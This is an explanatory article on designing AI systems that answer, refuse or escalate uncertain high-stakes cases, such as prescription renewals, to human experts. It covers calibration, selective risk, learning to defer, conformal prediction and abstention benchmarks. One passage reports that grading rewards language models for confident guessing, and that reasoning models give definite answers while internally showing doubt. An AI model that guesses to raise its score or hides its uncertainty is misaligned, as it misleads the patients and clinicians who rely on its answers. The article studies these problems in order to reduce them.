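# Refusal or escalation to human experts when a high-stakes AI output is uncertain

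## Refusal, escalation and the terms needed to compare them

AI systems now draft or make decisions that can hurt someone when they are wrong, such as whether to renew a prescription, pay an insurance claim or lend money. Software can often estimate which outputs rest on weak evidence. Designers then have to decide whether the system should give a doubtful output anyway, withhold it, or pass the case to a human expert. Engineers have worked on this choice since the 1950s, when the doubtful outputs were machine readings of printed characters. Much of the current work concerns medicine.

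### One doubtful case, five responses

Suppose a 68-year-old woman asks an automated service to renew her lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium and, in some patients, harm the kidneys, so doctors order periodic blood tests. The last result in her record is more than two years old, and she has nine tablets left.

The system can answer, which here means renewing the prescription. The patient collects her tablets that afternoon. If her kidneys are healthy, as they probably are, she has lost nothing. But if her potassium has risen, no one has checked it, and she goes on taking a drug that raises it further.

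It can also answer with a warning, renewing her tablets but adding a note that her blood test is overdue. Whether the test gets done then depends on her reading the note, believing it and booking an appointment, and she is the person least equipped to judge how much the test matters.

Refusal means that the system gives no output on the case and nobody else takes the case on. She sees a message that the service cannot process her request. Refusal can do harm, even though it looks like the cautious default. It protects her from a wrong renewal, but it also means that in nine days she stops taking a drug she needs.

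A referral is a refusal that tells the user where to seek help. The system declines to renew the patient's prescription, and she must act on the advice herself. A chatbot reply that ends with "see a doctor" is a referral, however considerate the wording, because no doctor has received the case. The patient's own doctor will not know she asked unless she gets an appointment and explains the problem, which she needs to do before her tablets run out.

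Escalation means that the system passes the case to a human expert, who then decides it. The patient's request goes to a clinician's queue, ideally with her record and the reason the system was uncertain. The clinician can do things the software couldn't, such as renew her prescription for 30 days, order the blood test or phone her. The patient only has to wait, but that may take an hour or four days, and the clinician may study her record or approve the request without reading it.

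Withholding means not showing an output, and refusal, referral and escalation all involve it. The research literature mostly calls this "abstaining" or "rejecting" and often doesn't specify who handles the case next. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues of systems that divide decisions between people and machines, notes that humans play no active part in the standard framework for rejection, although a larger system may send them the rejected cases. If a vendor tells a hospital that a product "abstains when uncertain", the hospital still doesn't know whether anyone will review the cases on which it abstains.

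Real systems can combine these responses, and they can also try to resolve the uncertainty first. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor's laptop can be approved as an exception under the travel budget. The assistant finds clauses about employees but very little about contractors. It can search again, and if the support is still weak, it can attach a warning or hold the draft until a human has reviewed it. For the lisinopril request, the equivalent of searching again would be to ask the woman whether another clinic has tested her blood since.

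### Confidence, coverage and selective risk

Confidence is the system's own estimate of the chance that its output is right. Calibration is how closely that estimate matches how often the system is actually right. If a system assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 renewals and about 180 turn out to be right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 150 are right, it is overconfident, and those patients face a 25% chance of error rather than the 10% implied by its confidence.

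Overconfidence is common. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, a study of AI prescribing, point to earlier findings that neural networks are systematically miscalibrated and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, tend to be too sure of themselves. How much this matters depends on the use. As Xia and colleagues observe, a signal can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. To put cases in order of doubt, a reviewer needs only a sound ranking. A rule that stops the system at a fixed number needs that number to mean what it states. (How to obtain such numbers is a subject in itself.)

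The threshold is a fixed limit on the estimated chance of error, above which the system stops answering on its own. With a threshold of 5%, the system answers when it is 97% confident and withholds its answer when it is 90% confident. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers on its own, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the system answered all of 1,000 renewal requests and got 60 wrong, its coverage would be 100% and its selective risk would be 6%.

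| | Requests | System's output right | System's output wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers | 800 | 784 | 16 |
| System withholds | 200 | 156 | 44 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 940 | 60 |

Coverage is 80%. Selective risk is 16 in 800, or 2%, down from 6%. But 156 requests that the system would have handled correctly (second row) now wait for a person or go unanswered.

Neither measure depends on what happens to the 200 withheld cases, so a service that refuses them all scores the same as one that sends them all to a pharmacist. To compare the two services, one has to track the final outcomes of those cases. If the pharmacist gets 10 of the 200 wrong, the whole process makes 26 errors in 1,000. If the pharmacist approves whatever the system would have put out, the total returns to 60, and the service has paid for 200 reviews that prevented no errors.

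*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to handle the trade-off between selective risk and coverage. A designer can set the highest tolerable selective risk and maximize coverage within that limit, or set the coverage and minimize selective risk. A clinic with staff to review only 200 of every 1,000 requests has to use the second approach because its staffing limits how many requests the model can escalate.

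### Two sources of doubt

Researchers commonly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces the distinction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge, because it has seen too few similar cases. An example might be a prescription renewal for someone with a transplanted kidney and an unusual set of other drugs, and more relevant training data would reduce the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself. An 84-year-old who has fallen twice may be safer on her blood pressure drug, because it prevents strokes, or safer off it, because it makes her dizzy. Good doctors with the full record could disagree, and more training data would not settle the question.

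Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases call for different handling. LaRocco and colleagues put matched examples of the two to 136 US clinicians who prescribe. The clinicians preferred a summary of the competing options for the ambiguous case, but their preference shifted towards no AI recommendation for the unfamiliar one. The reason for withholding a recommendation is that one with no sound basis may still sway the reader through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.

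A single confidence score doesn't show whether an input is ambiguous or unlike the training data. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) demonstrates this with software that reads facial expressions. Faces on which human labellers disagreed and images unlike the training data both fell on the same side of any single threshold, while a pair of scores, one for each kind of doubt, could separate them. The software then defers the ambiguous faces and rejects the unfamiliar images. Rejection may be fine for photographs, but a patient unlike those in the training data still needs a decision, and arguably needs a doctor more than most patients do.

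Ambiguity and unfamiliarity are also harder to separate than their names suggest. In the same experiment, the ambiguity score had a correlation of 0.66 with disagreement among the labellers, and the unfamiliarity score had a correlation of 0.59, so the two scores were measuring much of the same thing. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that casts doubt on whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be cleanly separated in large models. Designers should therefore treat the label "ambiguous" or "unfamiliar" on a given case as an estimate.

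The lisinopril request doesn't fit neatly into either kind. The system may have seen thousands of patients like this one, and doctors would hardly disagree about her if they had her blood test result, but the record doesn't include it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "ambiguity rejection" from "novelty rejection", which is for cases too unlike the training data, and places missing information under ambiguity. The reasoning is that if the record omits the fact that separates safe patients from unsafe ones, the two groups look identical, however many such records the system sees. That is correct if the system has only the record to go on, but a blood test would settle the matter in a day or so.

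Experts seem to disagree more when information is missing than when the medicine itself is uncertain. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed how physicians graded AI replies to health questions. The physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question was unclear or lacked context. They split on 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain, practically the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. The physicians were grading written replies, not treating patients, and the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Even so, the result casts doubt on the common practice of treating expert disagreement as a direct measure of aleatoric uncertainty. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) takes this approach and trains a model to predict the spread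 of expert opinion. Some of that spread may come from missing facts that a phone call could supply. A system that can look up or ask for a missing fact should do so before escalating to an expert.

### Stakes as a separate test

Confidence measures how likely an output is to be correct, not how much harm an error would cause. A confidence of 98% means an expected error rate of one in 50. That rate might be acceptable for a hay fever tablet, but it is not acceptable for methotrexate, an arthritis drug that can damage the bone marrow in a patient whose kidneys are failing.

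The cost rules for setting thresholds demand more confidence where a mistake would be more serious. A stricter approach is to bar a whole category of output from automation, however confident the system is. The clinicians surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues distinguished between categories of prescription. At most 5% supported letting AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off for new prescriptions of any kind or for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, support was 14% where the patient had complex medical needs and 23.5% where the patient did not. The survey, distributed through the email lists of several institutions, measured opinions rather than harm. Utah also restricts automation by category, and its trial of AI prescribing covers only renewals, for 192 drugs.

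Such bars have a practical justification. A system can report 99.9% confidence, but to back that figure with evidence someone has to check about 3,000 similar cases and find no mistakes, and for a rarely used drug those cases may not exist. The objection is that a bar sends every patient on a listed drug into the queue, so the many whose renewals are routine have to wait too. The design should at least keep the two tests separate, first checking whether a machine may decide this kind of case and then whether it is confident enough about this one.

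### Where the ideas came from

In 1957, C. K. Chow derived the best rule for deciding when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a doubtful one. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes how the rule trades errors against rejections. The machine withholds its decision when the probability of the most likely reading is below a threshold, and the character is rescanned or inspected manually. The original reject option therefore allowed for escalation, although the mathematics does not model the inspector. Chow showed that the first rejections remove errors most efficiently and that removing the last few errors requires excessive rejection. He also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates, without checking any answers, if the machine's probabilities are correct, as the theory assumes.

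Four decades later, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. They adopted the term "selective classification" and asked what a system can guarantee when it has learned from a limited set of examples. For instance, a designer might want the greatest coverage possible at 2% error. They paid special attention to the case where no errors are allowed. One safe strategy is to answer only when every rule that fits the training examples gives the same answer. This can leave useful coverage when the list of candidate rules is finite, but when it is infinite, even for a family as simple as straight-line boundaries between two classes, the system must reject everything in some situations. Their analysis also assumes that a perfect rule exists, which excludes cases on which experts would disagree.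 *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extended the approach to modern networks, with a method for keeping selective risk below a chosen target.

None of this work accounted for how good the expert was. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) did so with a method they named learning to defer, which trains a system to pass a case to the expert when the expert is likely to do better. In their example, a system may be poor at spotting the rare form of melanoma (a skin cancer) that has no pigment. A reject option would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the system should answer despite its doubt. They proved that the older reject option is a special case of their method, in which the expert's errors carry the same penalty on every case.

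Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using a second computer model instead of a human expert. The second model had information that the first lacked, but in one experiment they made it unreliable for one group by randomly reversing 30% of its decisions about that group. The trained system learned to pass the second model fewer cases from that group and more from the other, and the best combinations were more accurate than either model alone.

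The gain depends on the expert having something that the system lacks. Punzi and colleagues warn that if a system calls on people only for difficult cases, they may find those cases just as difficult. Later work, including Mao, Mohri and Zhong's *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, extends the method to several experts. But Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (2026) finds that most approaches still do not allow for changes in data and expert behaviour over time. The original formulation models the expert as a fixed function, whose accuracy does not change over a day of cases.

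## Estimating which outputs are likely to be wrong

Chow assumed in his rule for rejecting doubtful characters that the machine's probabilities were correct. In practice, designers have to estimate them, and can choose among several signals that require different resources and miss different errors.

### Class probabilities and disagreement between models

A classifier, meaning software that sorts cases into categories, usually produces a probability for each category. A network reading an endoscopy image (a picture from a camera inside the body) might give "abnormal" 0.9 and "normal" 0.1. The simplest signal is the higher of the two numbers. Many studies use entropy instead, which measures how evenly the probability spreads across the categories. With two categories, and a probability p for the first, it is

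H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9 and about 0.08 when p is 0.99.

These numbers take no extra computation, but they come from a single network that may be overconfident. An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, and their disagreement is a second signal. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) trained 50 networks per diagnosis and measured how evenly their votes split. One task, identifying heart attacks from hospital discharge summaries, was scored by F1, which combines the share of positive diagnoses that are right with the share of true cases found. When the 51% of patients with the most divided votes were deferred, F1 on the rest reached 0.90, up from 0.74.

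Using several networks instead of one can improve accuracy only slightly. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared five networks with one on the quarter of images with the most confident readings. Accuracy was 0.852 with five and 0.843 with one.

Agreement is also weak evidence that an output is correct when all the networks learned from the same narrow data. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut, 2026) tested three networks with quite different designs, all trained on scans of the same 103 patients. On scans from elsewhere, the three failed on largely the same patients, and averaging their outputs never beat the best single network.

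### Signals from language models

A language model can state its confidence in an answer. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) asked GPT-5 and models from DeepSeek and Mistral to make thousands of yes-or-no judgements about sentences, such as whether someone had deleted a "the", and to rate their confidence in each judgement on a five-point scale. They compared the ratings with those of an ideal observer that uses all the information behind each answer. All three models' ratings helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but always less well than the ideal observer's. Mistral's model sometimes used only two of the five points, which gives a designer few thresholds to choose from.

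Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups the answers by meaning, so that "40 mg" and "forty milligrams" count as one, and computes the entropy across the groups. If nine of ten answers about a maximum dose agree, the entropy is 0.47. If they split four, three, two and one, it is 1.85. The method works because a model without the relevant knowledge tends to produce arbitrary, conflicting answers, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains. It fails when the model has learned an error well. For example, if the training text repeats an outdated dose, all ten answers may agree on it. Asking repeatedly also multiplies the running cost.

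A separate model can learn to identify outputs that are likely to be wrong. Liu and colleagues added a second network that took all 50 probabilities, plus two measures of their spread, and either gave a diagnosis or deferred. The second network mattered most for predicting whether patients had other chronic illnesses. A threshold on divided votes was no use for that task because too many of the errors were made with high confidence, but the second network raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 by deferring 49% of patients.

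The component that decides whether to defer can also be wrong, so in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) estimate its uncertainty. They found that using this estimate led to safer decisions in tasks such as classifying images and hate speech.

### Unfamiliar inputs and conformal prediction

A test for unfamiliar inputs measures how far a new case lies from the training cases. It can use simple properties such as a patient's age, or the network's internal representation of the case. The hard part is choosing a property that predicts failure. In the liver study, the thickness of the scan slices differed by a factor of 2.5 between the training scans and the main outside set, so a test on scanner settings would have flagged the outside scans. But slice thickness did not predict failure once Kutlu and colleagues had accounted for tumour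 size, and the test can't use tumour size because it is unknown until the tumour has been found.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of plausible answers. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses it to decide which cases go to an expert. The designer needs calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training. Each case gets a score for how poorly the model's output fits the right answer, for instance one minus the probability the model gave that answer. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases and the designer wants 95% of the sets to contain the right answer. The 951st score, counting from the lowest, becomes the cut-off. If that score is 0.88, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.12. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system gives it; otherwise, the case goes to an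 expert.

The method guarantees that at least 95% of sets will contain the right answer, even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets. Statisticians call this a coverage guarantee, where "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of cases that the system answers. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and future cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can violate this assumption without any visible sign.

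Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases, and the error rate can be higher among cases that no expert sees. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets contain one answer and the other 500 contain several. The guarantee allows about 50 sets to miss the right answer. If the larger sets all contain it, all 50 misses are among the single-answer sets, so selective risk is 10%.

Bary and colleagues tested the method on two collections of everyday photographs and reached accuracies of 99.57% and 99.40%, better than either the model or the best human labeller alone. They used labels that people had given earlier in place of experts, so the result doesn't show how a reviewer working through a queue would perform.

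### Checking calibration

To check calibration, the designer takes cases with known outcomes, groups them by stated confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases.

| Average stated confidence | Cases | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 558 (93%) | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 (55%) | 5 points |

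The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of cases, which here is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.7 points. But a designer who sets a threshold near 80% confidence is relying on the middle row, where the gap is 10 points, more than twice the average.

The measure also doesn't show the direction of the gap. In the liver study, two of the models were overconfident on one outside set of scans and mostly underconfident on the other, though their calibration errors were similar. Designers should look at the groups as well as the average.

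Overconfidence is often easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, and a number above 1 makes every probability less extreme. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues divided by about 3 and cut the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036 on images unlike the training images. They needed labelled images from the new setting, and the model became no better at telling abnormal images from normal ones.

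Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help in choosing which cases to escalate. A system that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every case is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate likely errors from the rest. Servajean and Servajean describe the opposite case, a system that assigns 100% confidence when it is right and 99% when it is wrong. It is badly overconfident, yet a threshold between 99% and 100% would catch every error.

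### Drawing and reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a signal picks out errors. The designer ranks test cases from most to least confident, calculates the error rate (selective risk) among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and plots it against coverage. Two reference lines help interpret the curve. Deferring cases at random gives a flat line at the overall error rate. An oracle, which knows the right answers and so defers the worst outputs first, gives the lowest possible curve.

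In the endoscopy study, for example, Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues trained networks on 837 images with one pixel size to separate abnormal from normal images of the digestive tract, then tested them on 5,909 images of other sizes.

| Coverage | Images kept | Images deferred | Accuracy on kept images | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,909 | 0 | 0.683 | 31.7% |
| 75% | 4,432 | 1,477 | 0.727 | 27.3% |
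| 50% | 2,954 | 2,955 | 0.775 | 22.5% |
| 25% | 1,477 | 4,432 | 0.852 | 14.8% |

Risk falls steadily, so the signal is informative. But a clinic could not get selective risk below 10% even by deferring three images in four. When the researchers divided the images at random between training and testing, accuracy was 0.966 overall and perfect on the most confident quarter. A developer who had run only that test would have greatly overestimated the product's safety.

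The overall error rate also doesn't show which kinds of error remain. On the most confident quarter of images, sensitivity, the share of abnormal images that the system labels abnormal, was only 0.611. (For all images, the paper gives both 0.417 and 0.461.) Specificity, the share of normal images labelled normal, was 0.985 on the same quarter. The rates for that quarter imply that the system made about 220 errors on it, roughly 200 of which were missed abnormalities.

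Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that the method reliably identifies normal cases when it is confident, and that the deferred 75%, where most of the work of finding abnormalities remains, must go to experts. The second conclusion is right, but the first seems too generous. By the same arithmetic, about 18% of the images that the system kept and labelled normal were abnormal, and no expert would have seen them. The test was deliberately harsh, with few training images, and image size may have varied with the type of finding. Still, a designer should plot both sensitivity and accuracy against coverage.

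Kutlu and colleagues tested deferral with software that outlines liver tumours on CT scans. They scored each scan by the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). For their convolutional model, the average shortfall from a perfect score was 0.633 with random deferral, 0.456 with deferral by confidence and 0.436 with an oracle that ranks the scans perfectly, so confidence came close to the oracle. When they kept 70% of the 118 scans in the main external set, the mean Dice score rose from 0.366 to 0.516 and complete failures fell from 28.8% to 7.2%.

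This improvement came largely from deferring scans with small tumours. The software had outlined nothing on 22 of the 35 deferred scans. The median tumour volume was 1.9 mL on the deferred scans and 27 mL on those kept. Fewer than 2% of the training scans had under 5 mL of tumour, compared with 31.4% of the outside scans, so the software had been trained on very few small tumours. Deferral sent these tumours back to the radiologist but did not help the software find them, so the benefit depends on how carefully the radiologist then looks.

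### Why language models guess

A language model could flag its own doubtful cases by replying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models often produce a plausible falsehood instead. The first arises in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove for a simplified setting that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

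The second reason is the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores zero, so a model can always expect a higher score from guessing. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

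Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points for a confidence threshold t of 75% and 9 points for 90%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. At stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored worse than if they had abstained every time. The paper also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy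 under ordinary grading, so developers competing on leaderboards have a reason to leave it out.

Training experiments support the argument about incentives. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives "I don't know" the same credit as a right answer. After training with this reward, a small open model abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It still got about three in five of those answers wrong, so better incentives alone would not make it safe to use unsupervised.

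### What abstention tests measure

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models abstain when they should. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary fact or have no known answer. Others rest on a false premise or outdated information, have an unclear intention, or ask about a matter of opinion. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, without stating the dog's weight. A good reply points out that the weight is missing or asks for it.

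AbstentionBench tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the models often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could show internal signs that a problem was unsolvable when their replies did not mention it. In AbstentionBench, another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

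Those models are now old, and newer ones do better on some measures. In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored barely above zero on its AA-Omniscience test, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize abstaining. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the true gain is probably larger than the difference between these scores.

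Most of that score comes from answering more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, and a score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong. It abstained or answered in part on the remaining 9% or so, which means it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right. Guessing can increase while the overall score improves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points above its predecessor, while its rate of wrong answers among questions it did not get right rose 14 points to 50%.

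Versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest such rate in December 2026, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third at 8%. A model that refuses almost everything will do well on this measure, so a low rate does not show that a model abstains on the right questions.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests that more directly with multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. It gave eight current models each question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong option in its place. When the right answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. Abstention depended much more on the model than on whether the right answer was available. A designer who plans to escalate whenever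 a model replies "I don't know" should therefore run the same comparison on cases from the intended use.

### Confident errors, drift and differences between groups

A confidence threshold cannot catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. The third model in the liver study, a transformer, made many of these. On the scans where it missed the tumour entirely, its highest predicted probability averaged about 0.98, compared with 0.41 to 0.46 for the other two models. On one scan with a 127 mL tumour, it outlined the spleen instead, with a probability of up to 0.999. Deferring half the scans brought its mean Dice score to only 0.392, while the convolutional model reached 0.627. Before choosing a model, a buyer should ask how confident it was on its worst errors.

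A signal that works at launch can also become less reliable as patients, equipment or experts change. Kutlu and colleagues set a threshold on 15 scans from one source and applied it to the 118 from another. The transformer's threshold was meant to keep 70% of scans without review but kept only 40.7%, which would have sent nearly twice as many scans to reviewers as intended. The other two models kept 8 to 13 percentage points more scans than the target, so fewer would have been reviewed than intended.

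*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system in a changing environment should switch between deferral policies according to its uncertainty. Its methods beat existing ones in tests on fraud detection. Whether or not a system switches policies, someone has to keep checking its calibration on recent cases. Experts need to review a random sample of confident outputs as well as the deferred cases, because otherwise the operator won't learn how often the confident outputs are wrong.

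Abstaining on uncertain cases can raise a model's average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) found this tendency across five image and text datasets, and for some groups accuracy fell as the model abstained more. This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose it has learned to treat a chest drain on an X-ray as a sign of fluid around the lung. It will confidently miss the fluid in many patients who have no drain, and abstaining only on uncertain cases won't remove those errors.

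Jones and colleagues found that abstention helps all the groups if training first brings them to similar accuracy. In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021) proved that abstention can improve results for every group if a given score means the same thing in each. Both findings suggest drawing a separate risk-coverage curve for each group.

Deferral rates need the same check. In the liver study, the published percentages imply that when the system kept 70% of scans, it deferred about 23 of the 37 patients with under 5 mL of tumour (62%) and about 12 of the other 81 (15%). Slow review will therefore mostly delay patients with small tumours, and careless review will miss diagnoses mostly in the same group.

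### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger sends a case to an expert regardless of the confidence score. The most useful triggers cover missing data. In the prednisone example, a form that requires the dog's weight catches the problem even if the model would not have noticed it. For the lisinopril patient, the trigger might be that the record has no potassium result from the past year. Other triggers can cover drugs on an excluded list, patients outside the age range of the training data, or a conflict between two entries in the record.

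Triggers work when confidence scores fail because they don't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. But they can also escalate many correct outputs. In the endoscopy study, a rule that escalated any image of an unfamiliar size would have caught all the errors caused by the shift, but would have sent all 5,909 images to experts, including the 68% the system read correctly. Designers can also write triggers only for problems they foresee, so confidence scores are still needed for the rest.

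In the liver study, deferring only the 22 scans on which the software outlined nothing raised the mean Dice score from 0.366 to 0.450, more than half of the gain from deferring 35 scans by confidence ranking. This rule worked well partly because every patient in the test had a tumour, so an empty output was always an error. In a clinic where most scans show no tumour, an empty output is usually correct, and the same rule would send most patients to the radiologist.

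## Choosing between answering, refusing and handing the case to an expert

To decide how many cases the system should answer, and whether it should send the rest to an expert or refuse them, we need to know the loss from an error, a review and a refusal. A risk-coverage curve isn't enough to make these decisions because it doesn't include those losses. The losses can be measured in dollars or any other unit that puts a missed diagnosis and a wasted afternoon on the same scale.

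### The cost rule

A simple version of the rule needs five quantities. For a given case, p is the chance that the system's output is wrong, and L is the loss if a wrong output takes effect. A review costs c. The catch rate d is the share of the system's errors that reviewers find and correct. Refusing costs r, most of which falls on the person who asked. The expected cost of each response is:

Answer: pL

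Escalate: c + (1 − d)pL

Refuse: r

The system should choose the option with the lowest loss. Escalation adds a loss of c in every case, and errors that reviewers miss still cause their full harm. The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct output to a wrong one.

Escalating has a lower expected loss than answering when p is above c/(dL), and refusing has a lower expected loss than escalating when p is above (r − c)/((1 − d)L). So as doubt grows, the best response moves from answering to escalating to refusing. Experts may seem most valuable on the worst cases, but if they miss the same share of errors everywhere, more errors get past them where errors are more common. Escalation would be best over a wider range of p if reviewers took extra care with the worst cases, and over a narrower range if they struggled with the same cases as the machine, as Punzi and colleagues warn.

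There may also be no cases worth escalating. When answering and refusing have the same expected loss, so that pL = r, escalating has an expected loss of c + (1 − d)r, which is less than r only if c < dr. If escalating doesn't reduce the expected loss in this case, it won't in any other.

When escalation isn't available, the choice reduces to Chow's rule, which withholds the output if p is above r/L. Researchers usually set the loss from an error at 1 and state the loss from a rejection as a fraction of it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection loss of 0.2, for which the system needs more than 80% confidence to answer. It would answer at either 88% or 96% confidence, so a designer needs sound probabilities near the cut-offs but can tolerate rough ones elsewhere. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with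 Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off, and a proposal to set a separate threshold for each class of case.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a refusal cost that varies from case to case. A prescription service would need this, because refusing the woman with nine lisinopril tablets left does more harm than refusing someone with a three-month supply.

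Learning to defer compares answering with escalating. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective, which is the sum of the system's losses on the cases it keeps, the expert's losses on the cases it passes on, and a penalty for each case passed on. A system that is already trained does best to defer whenever its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty. In the notation above, the system's expected loss is pL and the expert's is (1 − d)pL, a difference of dpL, so the system should defer when dpL is at least c, the cut-off already derived. Without the expert's losses, the objective gives Chow's rule again, with the penalty applied to each refusal. Each rule covers only two of the three responses, so a service that can both refuse and escalate has to compare all three.

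### An example with 1,000 cases a day

Suppose an online prescription service receives 1,000 requests a day. A wrong output costs 1,000, a review costs 20, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Cases | Chance of error | Cost per case if answered | Cost per case if escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 0.5% | 5 | 22 |
| Doubtful | 200 | 5% | 50 | 40 |
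| Very doubtful | 100 | 25% | 250 | 120 |

If a refusal costs 60, the service should answer the clear cases, escalate the doubtful ones and refuse the very doubtful ones. That costs 700 × 5 + 200 × 40 + 100 × 60 = 17,500 a day. If a refusal costs 200, because people have no other way to get a prescription, the very doubtful cases should go to reviewers too, and the total is 23,500 a day.

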